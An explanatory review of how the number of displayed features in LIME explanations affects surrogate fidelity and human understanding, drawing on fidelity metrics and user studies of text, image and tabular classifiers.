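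A surrogate with a high R² can still miss what makes the model accurate. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fits linear surrogates to neural networks trained on regression data and calculates R² between the two sets of predictions. Some surrogates matched the network closely but lost its gains in accuracy over a simpler model. In several cases, they predicted the real data substantially worse than a linear model trained on the data directly. These surrogates covered the whole dataset rather than the neighbourhood of one input, and the paper did not test the effect of K. But the same thing can happen locally, where the 5% of the variance left unexplained may include a rare combination of words that the network handles well and a word list cannot show.

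A user can separate the error due to the linear form from the error due to the limit without running the classifier again, provided there are many more samples than units. The user fits one surrogate with all d units and another with only K to the same samples. The variance that the full surrogate leaves unexplained is due to the linear form, and the difference between the two R² values is the fidelity lost to the limit. For the classifier that needs both words, each error accounts for a third of the variance at K = 1, and raising K can recover only the third lost to the limit.

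### When more features do not help

Raising K never makes the surrogate less faithful on the samples used for the fit when the best set of each size is used, because a surrogate with K + 1 units can include the best K and set the extra coefficient to zero. The same is true of forward selection, which never drops a unit it has chosen.

The Lasso doesn't guarantee this. A unit may enter the Lasso path early because it tends to appear with two others that matter, then leave once those two have entered. The set for K + 1 therefore doesn't always contain the set for K, and it can fit worse than the smaller set after LIME re-estimates the coefficients.

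By default, the selection rule changes between K = 6 and K = 7. This can cause a similar drop in fidelity, because the units with the largest coefficients may not fit best as a group. In the earlier review with 200 mildly positive words, "dreadful" has a larger coefficient than "good", but "good" alone explains about five times as much variance.

On new samples, even the best set can get worse as it grows. Suppose that five of a document's 100 distinct words matter, and that a linear surrogate can explain at most half of the variance. If the other half behaves like random noise, 200 samples give roughly these results:

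| Words in the surrogate | R² on the fitted samples | R² on new samples |
|---|---|---|
| The five that matter | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| All 100 | 0.75 | 0 |

The larger surrogate looks much better on the samples it was fitted to, but it predicts new ones no better than a constant. With LIME's default of 5,000 samples, the difference nearly disappears, and the values on new samples are 0.50 and 0.49. Overfitting is therefore a small problem for an ordinary review and a fast classifier, but a serious one for a long prompt to a language model that the user can run only a few hundred times. In that case, a short list may be more faithful than a long one, as well as easier to read.

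### A test in which K was large enough

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses. They trained sparse logistic regression and decision trees on 1,600 book reviews and, separately, on 1,600 DVD reviews. They limited these models to ten features for any one review, so they knew the correct features for each of the 400 test reviews in each set. LIME drew 15,000 samples per review and returned K = 10 words.

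The measure was recall, the share of the correct features that appear in the explanation. LIME's average recall was above 90% for both models and both sets of reviews. Ten words picked at random from a review of 100 distinct words would have a recall of about 10%, so these results are strong evidence that LIME can find the right words in such models, including trees that depend on combinations of words.

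However, the recall experiment does not show how much fidelity explanations lose under a tight limit, because the list always had room for every feature the model used. With K = 5 and a model that uses ten features, recall could not exceed 50%. Recall also doesn't penalise wrong entries. If a model uses only four words, a list of ten that includes them scores 100% despite the six irrelevant ones. Recall doesn't test the coefficients either. For the classifier that needs two words together, an explanation that lists both has perfect recall, although its R² is only 2/3.

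Ribeiro and colleagues also tested models without the cap, including a random forest of 1,000 trees that used word embeddings. They labelled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if it changed when they removed those features from the review. A simulated user judged each prediction from the ten words in its explanation, by removing the untrustworthy words from the surrogate and checking whether the surrogate's prediction changed. LIME scored higher than three other methods for every model on both sets of reviews.

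Two of those three methods were unlikely to do well. They give no coefficients, so the simulated user rejected a prediction if any untrustworthy word appeared on the list. A random list of ten words avoids all the untrustworthy ones only about 6% of the time. The third method, which used the gradients of a simplified copy of the model, was a fairer comparison. The result suggests that ten words are often enough to predict the effect of deleting a quarter of the features. But K was 10 throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether five words would have done nearly as well.

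### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

One can also measure the cost of a short list by running the classifier on the list itself. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, uses two scores for this. If x is the full text and r is the set of displayed words, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

Suppose the probability of a class is 0.9 for the full text, 0.3 without the displayed words, and 0.8 with only the displayed words. Comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction depended on the displayed words. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) explains that sufficiency is a loss, so it should be low.

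The two scores can conflict for the same short explanation. The table shows this for the classifier that needs both words and for one that needs at least one of them.

| Output is 1 if the text contains | K | R² | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both words | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Both words | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| At least one of the words | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| At least one of the words | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |

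At K = 1, the explanation has perfect comprehensiveness and the worst possible sufficiency for the first classifier, and the reverse for the second. Reporting only one score can therefore hide the loss of fidelity caused by the limit. At K = 2, both scores are perfect, but R² is still 2/3. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on which units the explanation displays, so they don't reflect a linear surrogate's error in combining those units.

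*ERASER* averages each score over explanations that contain the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. The percentages make short and long documents comparable, but the average hides the effect of a limit. Suppose one method has sufficiency losses of 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0 at the five sizes, and another has a loss of 0.2 at every size, so both average 0.2. For a document of 100 tokens, the second method is better with K = 5 and the first is better with K = 10. For a document of 500 tokens, the average also includes an explanation of 250 tokens, which is too many to show a reader. The five separate values are therefore more useful than their mean for choosing K.

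Knab, Marton and Bartelt applied yes-or-no versions of both scores to images in the test of object-shaped regions described earlier. With SLIC, keeping only the three displayed regions preserved the prediction about twice as often as removing them changed it. So in many pictures the three regions were sufficient, but so was the rest of the image, as with the classifier that needs at least one of two words.

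A high comprehensiveness score may only mean that the classifier handles damaged inputs badly. *ICE* (2026) therefore compares each explanation with random ones. It covers ten language models and six reasoning tasks, and its units are the reasoning steps a model writes before answering. It counts an explanation as faithful under *ERASER* if comprehensiveness exceeds 0.5, and under its own method if the explanation beats random choices more than 55% of the time. The two methods gave different results in 44% of cases. In 92% of those, the explanation counted as faithful under *ERASER* but not under *ICE*, even though the raw scores were typically between 0.65 and 0.99.

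The share of disagreements depends on the two thresholds, and steps of reasoning are not words or super-pixels. Still, Jain and colleagues found the same problem when they blacked out squares of photographs. A curve of comprehensiveness against K needs a second curve for randomly chosen units, because deleting ten words does more damage than deleting five, whichever words they are. Only the gap between the curves reflects the quality of the explanation.

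### The error at the input being explained

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, compare LIME with two methods of their own at different limits on the number of features. Their methods require the surrogate to give exactly the classifier's output for the input being explained, a condition they call anchoring. LIME stays within the limit but systematically misses this output. Anchoring leaves the surrogate less freedom to fit the other samples. For the four-region picture with K = 2, it would correct the surrogate's output from 0.80 to 0.90 but lower R² from 91% to 85%. Koriche and colleagues likewise find that LIME sometimes has the lower average error over the samples, which they attribute to its lack of anchoring.

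They prefer a different measure, the relevance error, which is how far the classifier's output departs from its original output among inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent to the original input. In their example, a bank approves a loan, and the explanation lists the applicant's income and low debt. If the bank would refuse 2% of the other applicants who meet both conditions, the relevance error is 0.02. This is easier to interpret than R² because it measures how far one can rely on the listed features alone. For the classifier that needs two words, the relevance error is 0.5 with one word and 0 with both.

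Both their methods had a consistently lower relevance error than LIME as they varied the limit, the neighbourhood and the number of samples. Some advantage was to be expected, since they designed the methods to reduce this error.

Koriche and colleagues also prove a bound that connects the two kinds of error. For an anchored explanation with K features, the relevance error is at most

$$(1 + e^{-\kappa})^K$$

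times the average squared error over the samples, where a larger κ means that the samples stay closer to the original. An anchored surrogate gives the original output to every sample that keeps all K displayed features. On those samples, the surrogate's error is exactly the change in the classifier's output. If they make up a tenth of all samples, the average error among them can be up to ten times the overall average. The formula is the reciprocal of the share of samples that keep all K features.

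For K = 10, the factor is 1,024 when κ = 0 and each feature remains in half of the samples, but only 1.6 when κ = 3 and each feature changes in about 5% of them. When the neighbourhood is wide, a good average fit therefore guarantees much less about a long explanation than about a short one. The factor describes the worst case, and the relevance error can still fall as K rises, as it does for the two words.

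### Trees and interaction terms

A user can avoid the fidelity ceiling of a linear surrogate by choosing another kind of surrogate. *LIMEtree* (2020) uses a decision tree in which each branching point tests whether a unit is present. Each leaf gives the expected output for the samples that reach it. One tree covers several classes, so for the dog with the guitar, the same leaf would give probabilities for "electric guitar", "acoustic guitar" and "Labrador". LIME explains each class separately, and its three explanations may seem to contradict each other.

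The other option is to keep the linear surrogate and add interaction terms, which are coefficients for combinations of units. The table shows how large each surrogate must be to fit exactly, not counting the constant term.

| Classifier | Linear | Tree | Linear with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both of two words | Impossible | 3 leaves | 1 term |
| Needs exactly one of two words | Impossible | 4 leaves | 3 terms |
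| Adds up ten different contributions | 10 terms | Up to 1,024 leaves | 10 terms |

Trees thus represent combinations well but sums poorly. A tree that can split on every unit can match the classifier on all samples, but it may need 2^d leaves, or about a million for 20 regions. The usual algorithm can also miss a combination that a tree could express, because at each step it adds the split that reduces the error most. If the classifier requires exactly one of two words to be present, neither word reduces the error on its own, so the algorithm has no basis for splitting on either one first.

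*LIMEtree* compares tree and linear surrogates on photographs from ImageNet and CIFAR and finds that the trees follow the classifier more closely. LIME ran without feature selection in these experiments, so the difference comes from the linear form, not from a limit K. The second error therefore occurs with image classifiers, but the comparison doesn't show that a tree beats a linear surrogate when both have to be short enough to read.

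Reading a tree is also a different task from reading a list. The user can understand one output by following a single path, such as "fretboard visible, body of the guitar hidden", but has to compare many leaves to learn how much the fretboard matters in general. The paper's pilot study had eight participants, too few to establish how well people do this.

Interaction terms keep the familiar list but add thousands of candidate pairs for a long review, and with limited samples some pairs will look important by chance. Sokol and Flach describe one way to narrow the choice, a 2008 method called RuleFit. It trains a random forest, extracts rules from the trees and uses each rule as a feature in a linear model.

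The limit K is also harder to define once a list contains combinations, since ten pairs can involve 20 different words. The reader must also combine the entries correctly. For the classifier that needs exactly one of two words, the list would be +1 for each word and −2 for the pair, and the reader must add all three to see that the words have no net effect when both are present. Longer combinations, such as those SPEX finds, make this harder still.

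A compromise that takes less computation is to choose K units as usual and then test only the pairs among them. Ten words have 45 pairs, which LIME can test on the samples it already has. This would repair the fit for the classifier that needs both words. It would not help with "not" and "bad", because neither word would have been chosen.

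## How many features people can use

LIME will display as many words as the user asks for, so any upper limit on K has to come from the reader. It depends on what the reader is trying to do. Someone looking at explanations of the newsgroups classifier, which relied on message headers, might want to do any of these things:

- Predict what the classifier will output for a new or edited message. The reader needs the coefficients of all the words that matter and has to add them up.
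- Find out whether the classifier is any good. One revealing word, such as "Posting", can be enough.
- Repair the classifier by removing misleading words from its training data. Any misleading word missing from the lists stays in the data.
- Decide whether to accept a particular prediction. The reader has to notice when the classifier is wrong, and the words on the list may not help with that.

Three words may be plenty for exposing a bad classifier and far too few for repairing it.

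### Choosing, repairing and distrusting a classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues ran three studies with people in 2016. In one, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, chose between two versions of the newsgroups classifier. One version had learned from the original messages, the other from messages without many of the misleading words. The original version was more accurate on held-out messages, at 94.0% against 88.6%. It was less accurate on 1,638 web pages about religion, which lack the quirks of the newsgroups, at 57.3% against 69.0%.

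Each worker saw six messages with explanations of both versions side by side, at K = 6 words, and said which version would do better in the real world. In the four settings, with 100 workers each, the explanations came either from LIME or from the greedy method that removes one word after another, and the program chose the messages either at random or so that together they covered many important words. Workers were good at identifying the better version in every setting, and better with LIME than with the greedy method. Choosing messages for coverage also helped a lot. Someone with little time may therefore gain more from a better choice of messages than from a few extra words per message.

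The repair study started with ten workers, none of them experts in machine learning. Each read explanations of ten messages, at K = 10, and marked words that the classifier should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier separately for each worker. They showed each of the ten retrained classifiers to five new workers, which led to 50 classifiers, and then repeated the process with those. After three rounds they had 250 classifiers, and accuracy on the religious web pages had clearly improved.

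A round took 3.6 minutes on average, or about two seconds per displayed word. With messages chosen for coverage, the workers removed an average of 200 words over three rounds. They saw at most 300, so they removed at least two thirds of the words LIME displayed. They also largely agreed, since 174 of the 200 words were each selected by at least half of them. A longer list seems most useful for this kind of task, because the worker judges each word separately, so an eleventh word adds only about two seconds and may be another word to remove.

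In the third study, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training pictures stood in snow and none of the huskies did, so it learned to detect snow. The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They saw ten predictions, and the classifier was wrong about two of the animals, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. They said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. Then they saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions.

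| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The study had no separate control group, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. It also didn't test a good classifier, and trust would have fallen there too if explanations make people suspicious of any classifier. The students' mentions of snow are better evidence than the drop in trust, because relying on snow was the classifier's actual fault.

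None of the three studies varied K. People can evidently use explanations of six or ten words, but four words might have been enough for choosing a classifier, and twenty might have been better for repairing one.

### Two features or eight

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) varied the number of features. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 Mechanical Turk workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. In the first three, the model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the model's coefficients (the "clear" model), and others saw only its predictions (the "black box"). All participants saw the same apartments, all eight features of each one, and the same predictions for typical apartments.

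People who saw the clear two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. They could start from a constant and add $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. The clear eight-feature model was the hardest to predict, harder even than a black box. People who saw the eight-feature model also made the worst price estimates of their own. This comparison was not planned, but the pattern appeared in the first experiment, with 1,250 people, and again in the second, with 750.

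Being able to predict the model did not change how people used it. On typical apartments, they followed the clear two-feature model no more closely than the eight-feature black box in any of the three experiments that tested this (p = 0.50, 0.63 and 0.38). On average, they would have done better to accept the model's predictions unchanged.

The clear models even did some harm. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high. In the first two experiments, people who saw the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who saw a black box. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. It came back in the last experiment, which had 800 participants and used only the two-feature model, but a red warning that the apartment was unusual removed it.

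Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the harm to information overload. But two coefficients are hardly an overload, so people may instead have been busy with the arithmetic, or have trusted the formula because they could check it. If so, a smaller K would not solve the problem, but warning readers or asking for their own judgement first might.

The two-feature model in these experiments used no other features, whereas a LIME explanation with K = 2 may leave out hundreds used by the model it explains. The experiments therefore measured the benefit of a short list but not the loss of fidelity it can cause.

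### More to read, more time

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the length of sets of if-then rules, using 2, 5 or 10 lines. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatment of invented aliens, so participants could not rely on what they already knew. Of 300 people recruited for this comparison, 128 passed the practice questions.

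Each additional line added about one second to the response time, so going from two lines to ten added eight or nine seconds. It had no significant effect on accuracy. In the paper's text, length significantly affected response time only for food, but the table gives the smaller p-value for medicine, so the text has probably swapped the two. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think this is why the effects appeared in response times rather than in accuracy.

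The type of question made a bigger difference than the length of the explanation. Participants were asked either what the system would recommend or whether a given change in the alien's situation would change the recommendation. They took 14 to 21 seconds longer on questions about a change and got them wrong more often. A limit that suits one use of an explanation may therefore be too high or too low for another, even with the same reader.

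People also took longer to process new concepts than extra lines. Defining an additional concept in the rules and then referring to it by name added about six seconds to the response time, as much as five or six more lines did. Similarly, ten image patches showing recognisable objects may be easier to read than five showing unidentifiable texture.

*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) tested this kind of burden with pictures. A "concept" here is a named thing such as a bed or a lamp, and an explanation adds up scores for the concepts present in the picture. The study recruited 125 people on Mechanical Turk. Some of them ticked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts they could see in each of ten pictures, then chose which of four classes the model would predict.

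| Concepts listed | Median time per picture | Concepts present that people recognised | Accuracy in predicting the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |

The last column uses the class that scored highest given the concepts each person ticked. People spent 2.2 seconds per concept on the short list and 1.4 on the long one, which may be why they overlooked more concepts on the long list. Yet they predicted the model equally accurately with both lists. Their accuracy was also close to the 60.0% of a group that saw ten example pictures per class instead of concepts and needed only 11.6 seconds.

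The study recommends using fewer than 32 concepts, mainly because larger explanations take more effort and people prefer smaller ones. When participants chose between 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, with bar charts showing how often each explanation matched the model, 16 was the most popular choice at 33%, and only 6% chose 64. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses this advice as a standard for judging the length of explanations, and cites the finding that participants predicted the model most accurately with eight concepts. But eight was ahead by less than two points, while individual accuracies had standard deviations of 22 to 27 points, so the data give no reason to prefer eight concepts to 32 for predicting the model.

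### When too little is left

A text explanation can also be too short. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked 110 Mechanical Turk workers to guess from excerpts whether 100 film reviews were positive or negative. The workers saw 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of a review's text, with dots in place of the rest. A model had selected the visible words as its reasons for classifying the review. For comparison, the workers also judged reviews from randomly selected words of the same total length.

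At 10%, the model's selection did no better than the random one, with accuracies of 0.61 and 0.63 respectively. The significance test reported for this result compares the labels people chose rather than their accuracy. At 40%, the model's selection was clearly better, with F1 scores (which combine missed cases and false alarms) of about 0.80 for the model's selection and 0.70 for random words. Beyond 40%, additional text seemed to help less.

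In a review of 500 words, 10% is 50 words, five times as many as a LIME explanation with K = 10 shows. The experiment does not show that ten words are too few, because these workers had to reconstruct a review from fragments, while a reader of a LIME explanation can normally consult the whole text. It does apply to displays that hide everything except the top words, or grey out all but a few super-pixels. In an example from Shen and colleagues, an excerpt with the word "life-affirming" looks like praise, but the review does not express that view.

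The model had classified all 100 reviews correctly, so a person who understood a review could predict the model's answer without understanding the model.

### Predicting what a text model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their study to avoid this problem. They balanced the examples so that the model was right on half of them and wrong on the other half, which made guessing the true label useless for predicting the model's output. They also measured how well participants could predict the output before seeing any explanations. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics.

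The students took two kinds of test. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's output, and predicted the output for an edited version of that input. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one in view.

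LIME explanations showed five features with their coefficients, the constant term, and the surrogate's prediction. The table combines both tests. The starting accuracy is an average over all participants, including those who used other explanation methods.

| Data | Accuracy without explanations | Change with LIME, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 62.7% | +1.0 | −8.6 to +10.6 |
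| Table of personal data, predicting income | 70.7% | +11.3 | +2.4 to +20.1 |

LIME helped with the table, but there was no sign that it helped with text. The interval for text is wide enough to include a useful improvement, so word lists may still help. One likely reason for the difference is that a table describes every person with the same columns, so what a student learns about the effect of education applies to the next person. In text, a word such as "bittersweet" may never occur in another review.

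In one of the failures, a larger K would not have helped, because the important words were already on LIME's list of five. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. It classified an edited version, with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" in place of "bittersweet", "rich" and "human", as negative. All three replaced words were on the list, but each had a coefficient below 0.04, while the constant term was 0.91, so a student who read the list correctly would have expected the prediction to stay positive.

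Hase and Bansal also gave people more information by combining LIME with three other kinds of explanation, including a similar example from the training data and an edit that would change the prediction. Accuracy rose by 3.8 points for text and 0.3 for tables, but neither change was statistically significant.

Later tests have continued to use LIME for comparison. In *Proto-lm* (2023), for instance, people predicted a language model's classifications with the help of similar training examples, and did better than with a random baseline. Human studies are slow and hard to scale, so some researchers now use language models as substitute readers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these substitutes can predict the classifier's output without relying on the explanation. They would also be a poor guide to K, because a language model can easily process a list of 500 words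 that would exhaust a person.

### Seven items, or four

Many papers justify short explanations by the limits of working memory, usually citing George Miller's 1956 article on "the magical number seven, plus or minus two". *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), on explaining predictions by typical examples, warns that too many examples exceed working memory and calls for experiments to find an equivalent of Miller's number for tables.

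Miller discussed two main kinds of experiment. In one, people heard a tone and had to say which of several known tones it was. They began to make mistakes when there were more than about six tones. In the other, people heard a list of digits, letters or words once and could repeat about seven from memory. In a 2001 review, Nelson Cowan argued that the limit is closer to four when people cannot rehearse the items or group them.

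A reader of a word list faces a different task, because they don't have to recite the list. It stays on the screen, often next to the text with the same words highlighted, and the reader can look at it as often as necessary. Such a task may need little memory. In the repair study, for example, the workers could judge "Posting" and forget it before they moved on to the next word.

Miller's items also don't correspond to LIME's units. As Lage and colleagues point out, "CIAFBINSA" is easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA, which turns nine letters into three items. Similarly, ten super-pixels that form a dog may be a single item to a viewer, while ten scattered patches of background are ten items. If K had to match the number of items a person can hold in memory, it would have to change with the picture.

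In the experiments described above, people were no less accurate with ten rules than with two, and they predicted the model's output as well with 32 concepts as with eight. If they could handle only about seven items, their performance should have dropped sharply near that number. They did need more time with more rules or concepts, and with more concepts they overlooked a larger share of them.

Working memory matters when readers have to do sums in their heads or carry information from one explanation to another. In the forward test, the students could not look back at the 16 explained examples while they made their predictions, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned. At five words per example, they could have had up to 80 coefficients to remember. The results for explanations based on similar training examples fit this account. Accuracy rose by 9.5 points in the counterfactual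 test, where the explanation stayed in view, and fell by 2.6 points in the forward test. LIME's gains were similar in the two tests, at 5.3 and 5.7 points, and neither was statistically significant.

People's limited memory is therefore a weak reason to choose seven words over twelve. It is a better reason to keep explanations on the screen and do the arithmetic for the reader. For example, a program could let the reader cross out words and display the new sum.

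### Different readers

Adding words to an explanation helps little if the reader doesn't know the subject well enough to tell which ones are suspicious. The workers who repaired the newsgroups classifier could spot "Posting" as suspicious, but few of them could have judged words from a hospital's discharge notes.

Professionals are not necessarily better at using highlights. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how often tutors and people recruited online made wrong decisions about tutoring when the AI's suggestion was right. Highlighting passages had no significant effect on these mistakes (p = 0.134), while a written explanation did (p = 0.004). The tutors made more of these mistakes than the others when they saw highlights, but not significantly more when they saw only the written reasons. Highlights do not provide an argument, and the tutors may have needed one before they would give up their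 own opinion.

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), participants had to identify fake reviews. The vast majority judged word highlighting negatively, though a few thought it could save time. Some asked for more selective highlights and for notes on why particular words mattered. A smaller K would make the highlights more selective but wouldn't provide those notes.

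*DxHF* (2025) reports that a study by Joshi and Vogel found that people read better when the number of highlighted words is limited. This finding is about how well people take in a text, not how well they understand a classifier.

A larger K also uncovers more of an image, which can make the object easier to recognise. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) asked 43 people to name the object in a masked image, and kept the visible area equal across methods so that none had this advantage. An experiment on K would have to vary the visible area.

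### Short and convincing

People tend to like short explanations, which clearly save time, but they don't necessarily learn from the explanations they like. In Hase and Bansal's study, students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for whether it showed why the model had made its prediction. LIME got the highest average rating for both text and tables, although it had not measurably improved the students' own predictions for text. The ratings also didn't indicate which explanations were useful. For text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in the students' accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

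A display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display of AI agents' work on people who had to check that work. The new display made users somewhat faster and raised their confidence by 0.56 standard deviations, but had no clear effect on their accuracy. Confidence rose most, by 0.85, when users accepted a wrong answer. The display was not a list of words, but a neat bar chart might well have the same effect.

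A short word list can hide a fault in a classifier. Suppose the newsgroups classifier's three largest coefficients for a message belong to "God", "atheist" and "belief", and the fourth to "Posting", a word unrelated to religion. An explanation with K = 3 is easier to read than one with K = 4 and makes the classifier look sensible, but it leaves out "Posting", which would give the reader a reason to doubt the classifier.

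Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of medical decision support by Bussone and colleagues, in which overly detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the system too much. People given short explanations or none did not rely on it too much, but they trusted it less. People can also miss a suspicious word in a long list with forty harmless ones. But short explanations can reduce trust in a classifier too, as they did for the students who stopped trusting the wolf classifier. *HoT* (2025) cites a 2019 study by Ramírez and colleagues in which good highlights saved people time and effort, while poor ones made them less accurate.

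A developer could choose K for a real tool by running an experiment on its users. The developer would randomly assign them to lists of, for example, 3, 6, 12 or 25 words from the same surrogate, always shown with the full text. One more group would get no explanation and another would get randomly chosen words, to separate the effect of the information from the effect of having a list. Half of the predictions should be wrong, so that people cannot score well by agreeing with everything. The developer would then compare how often each group made the right decision and how long it took, and analyze the users' ratings separately.
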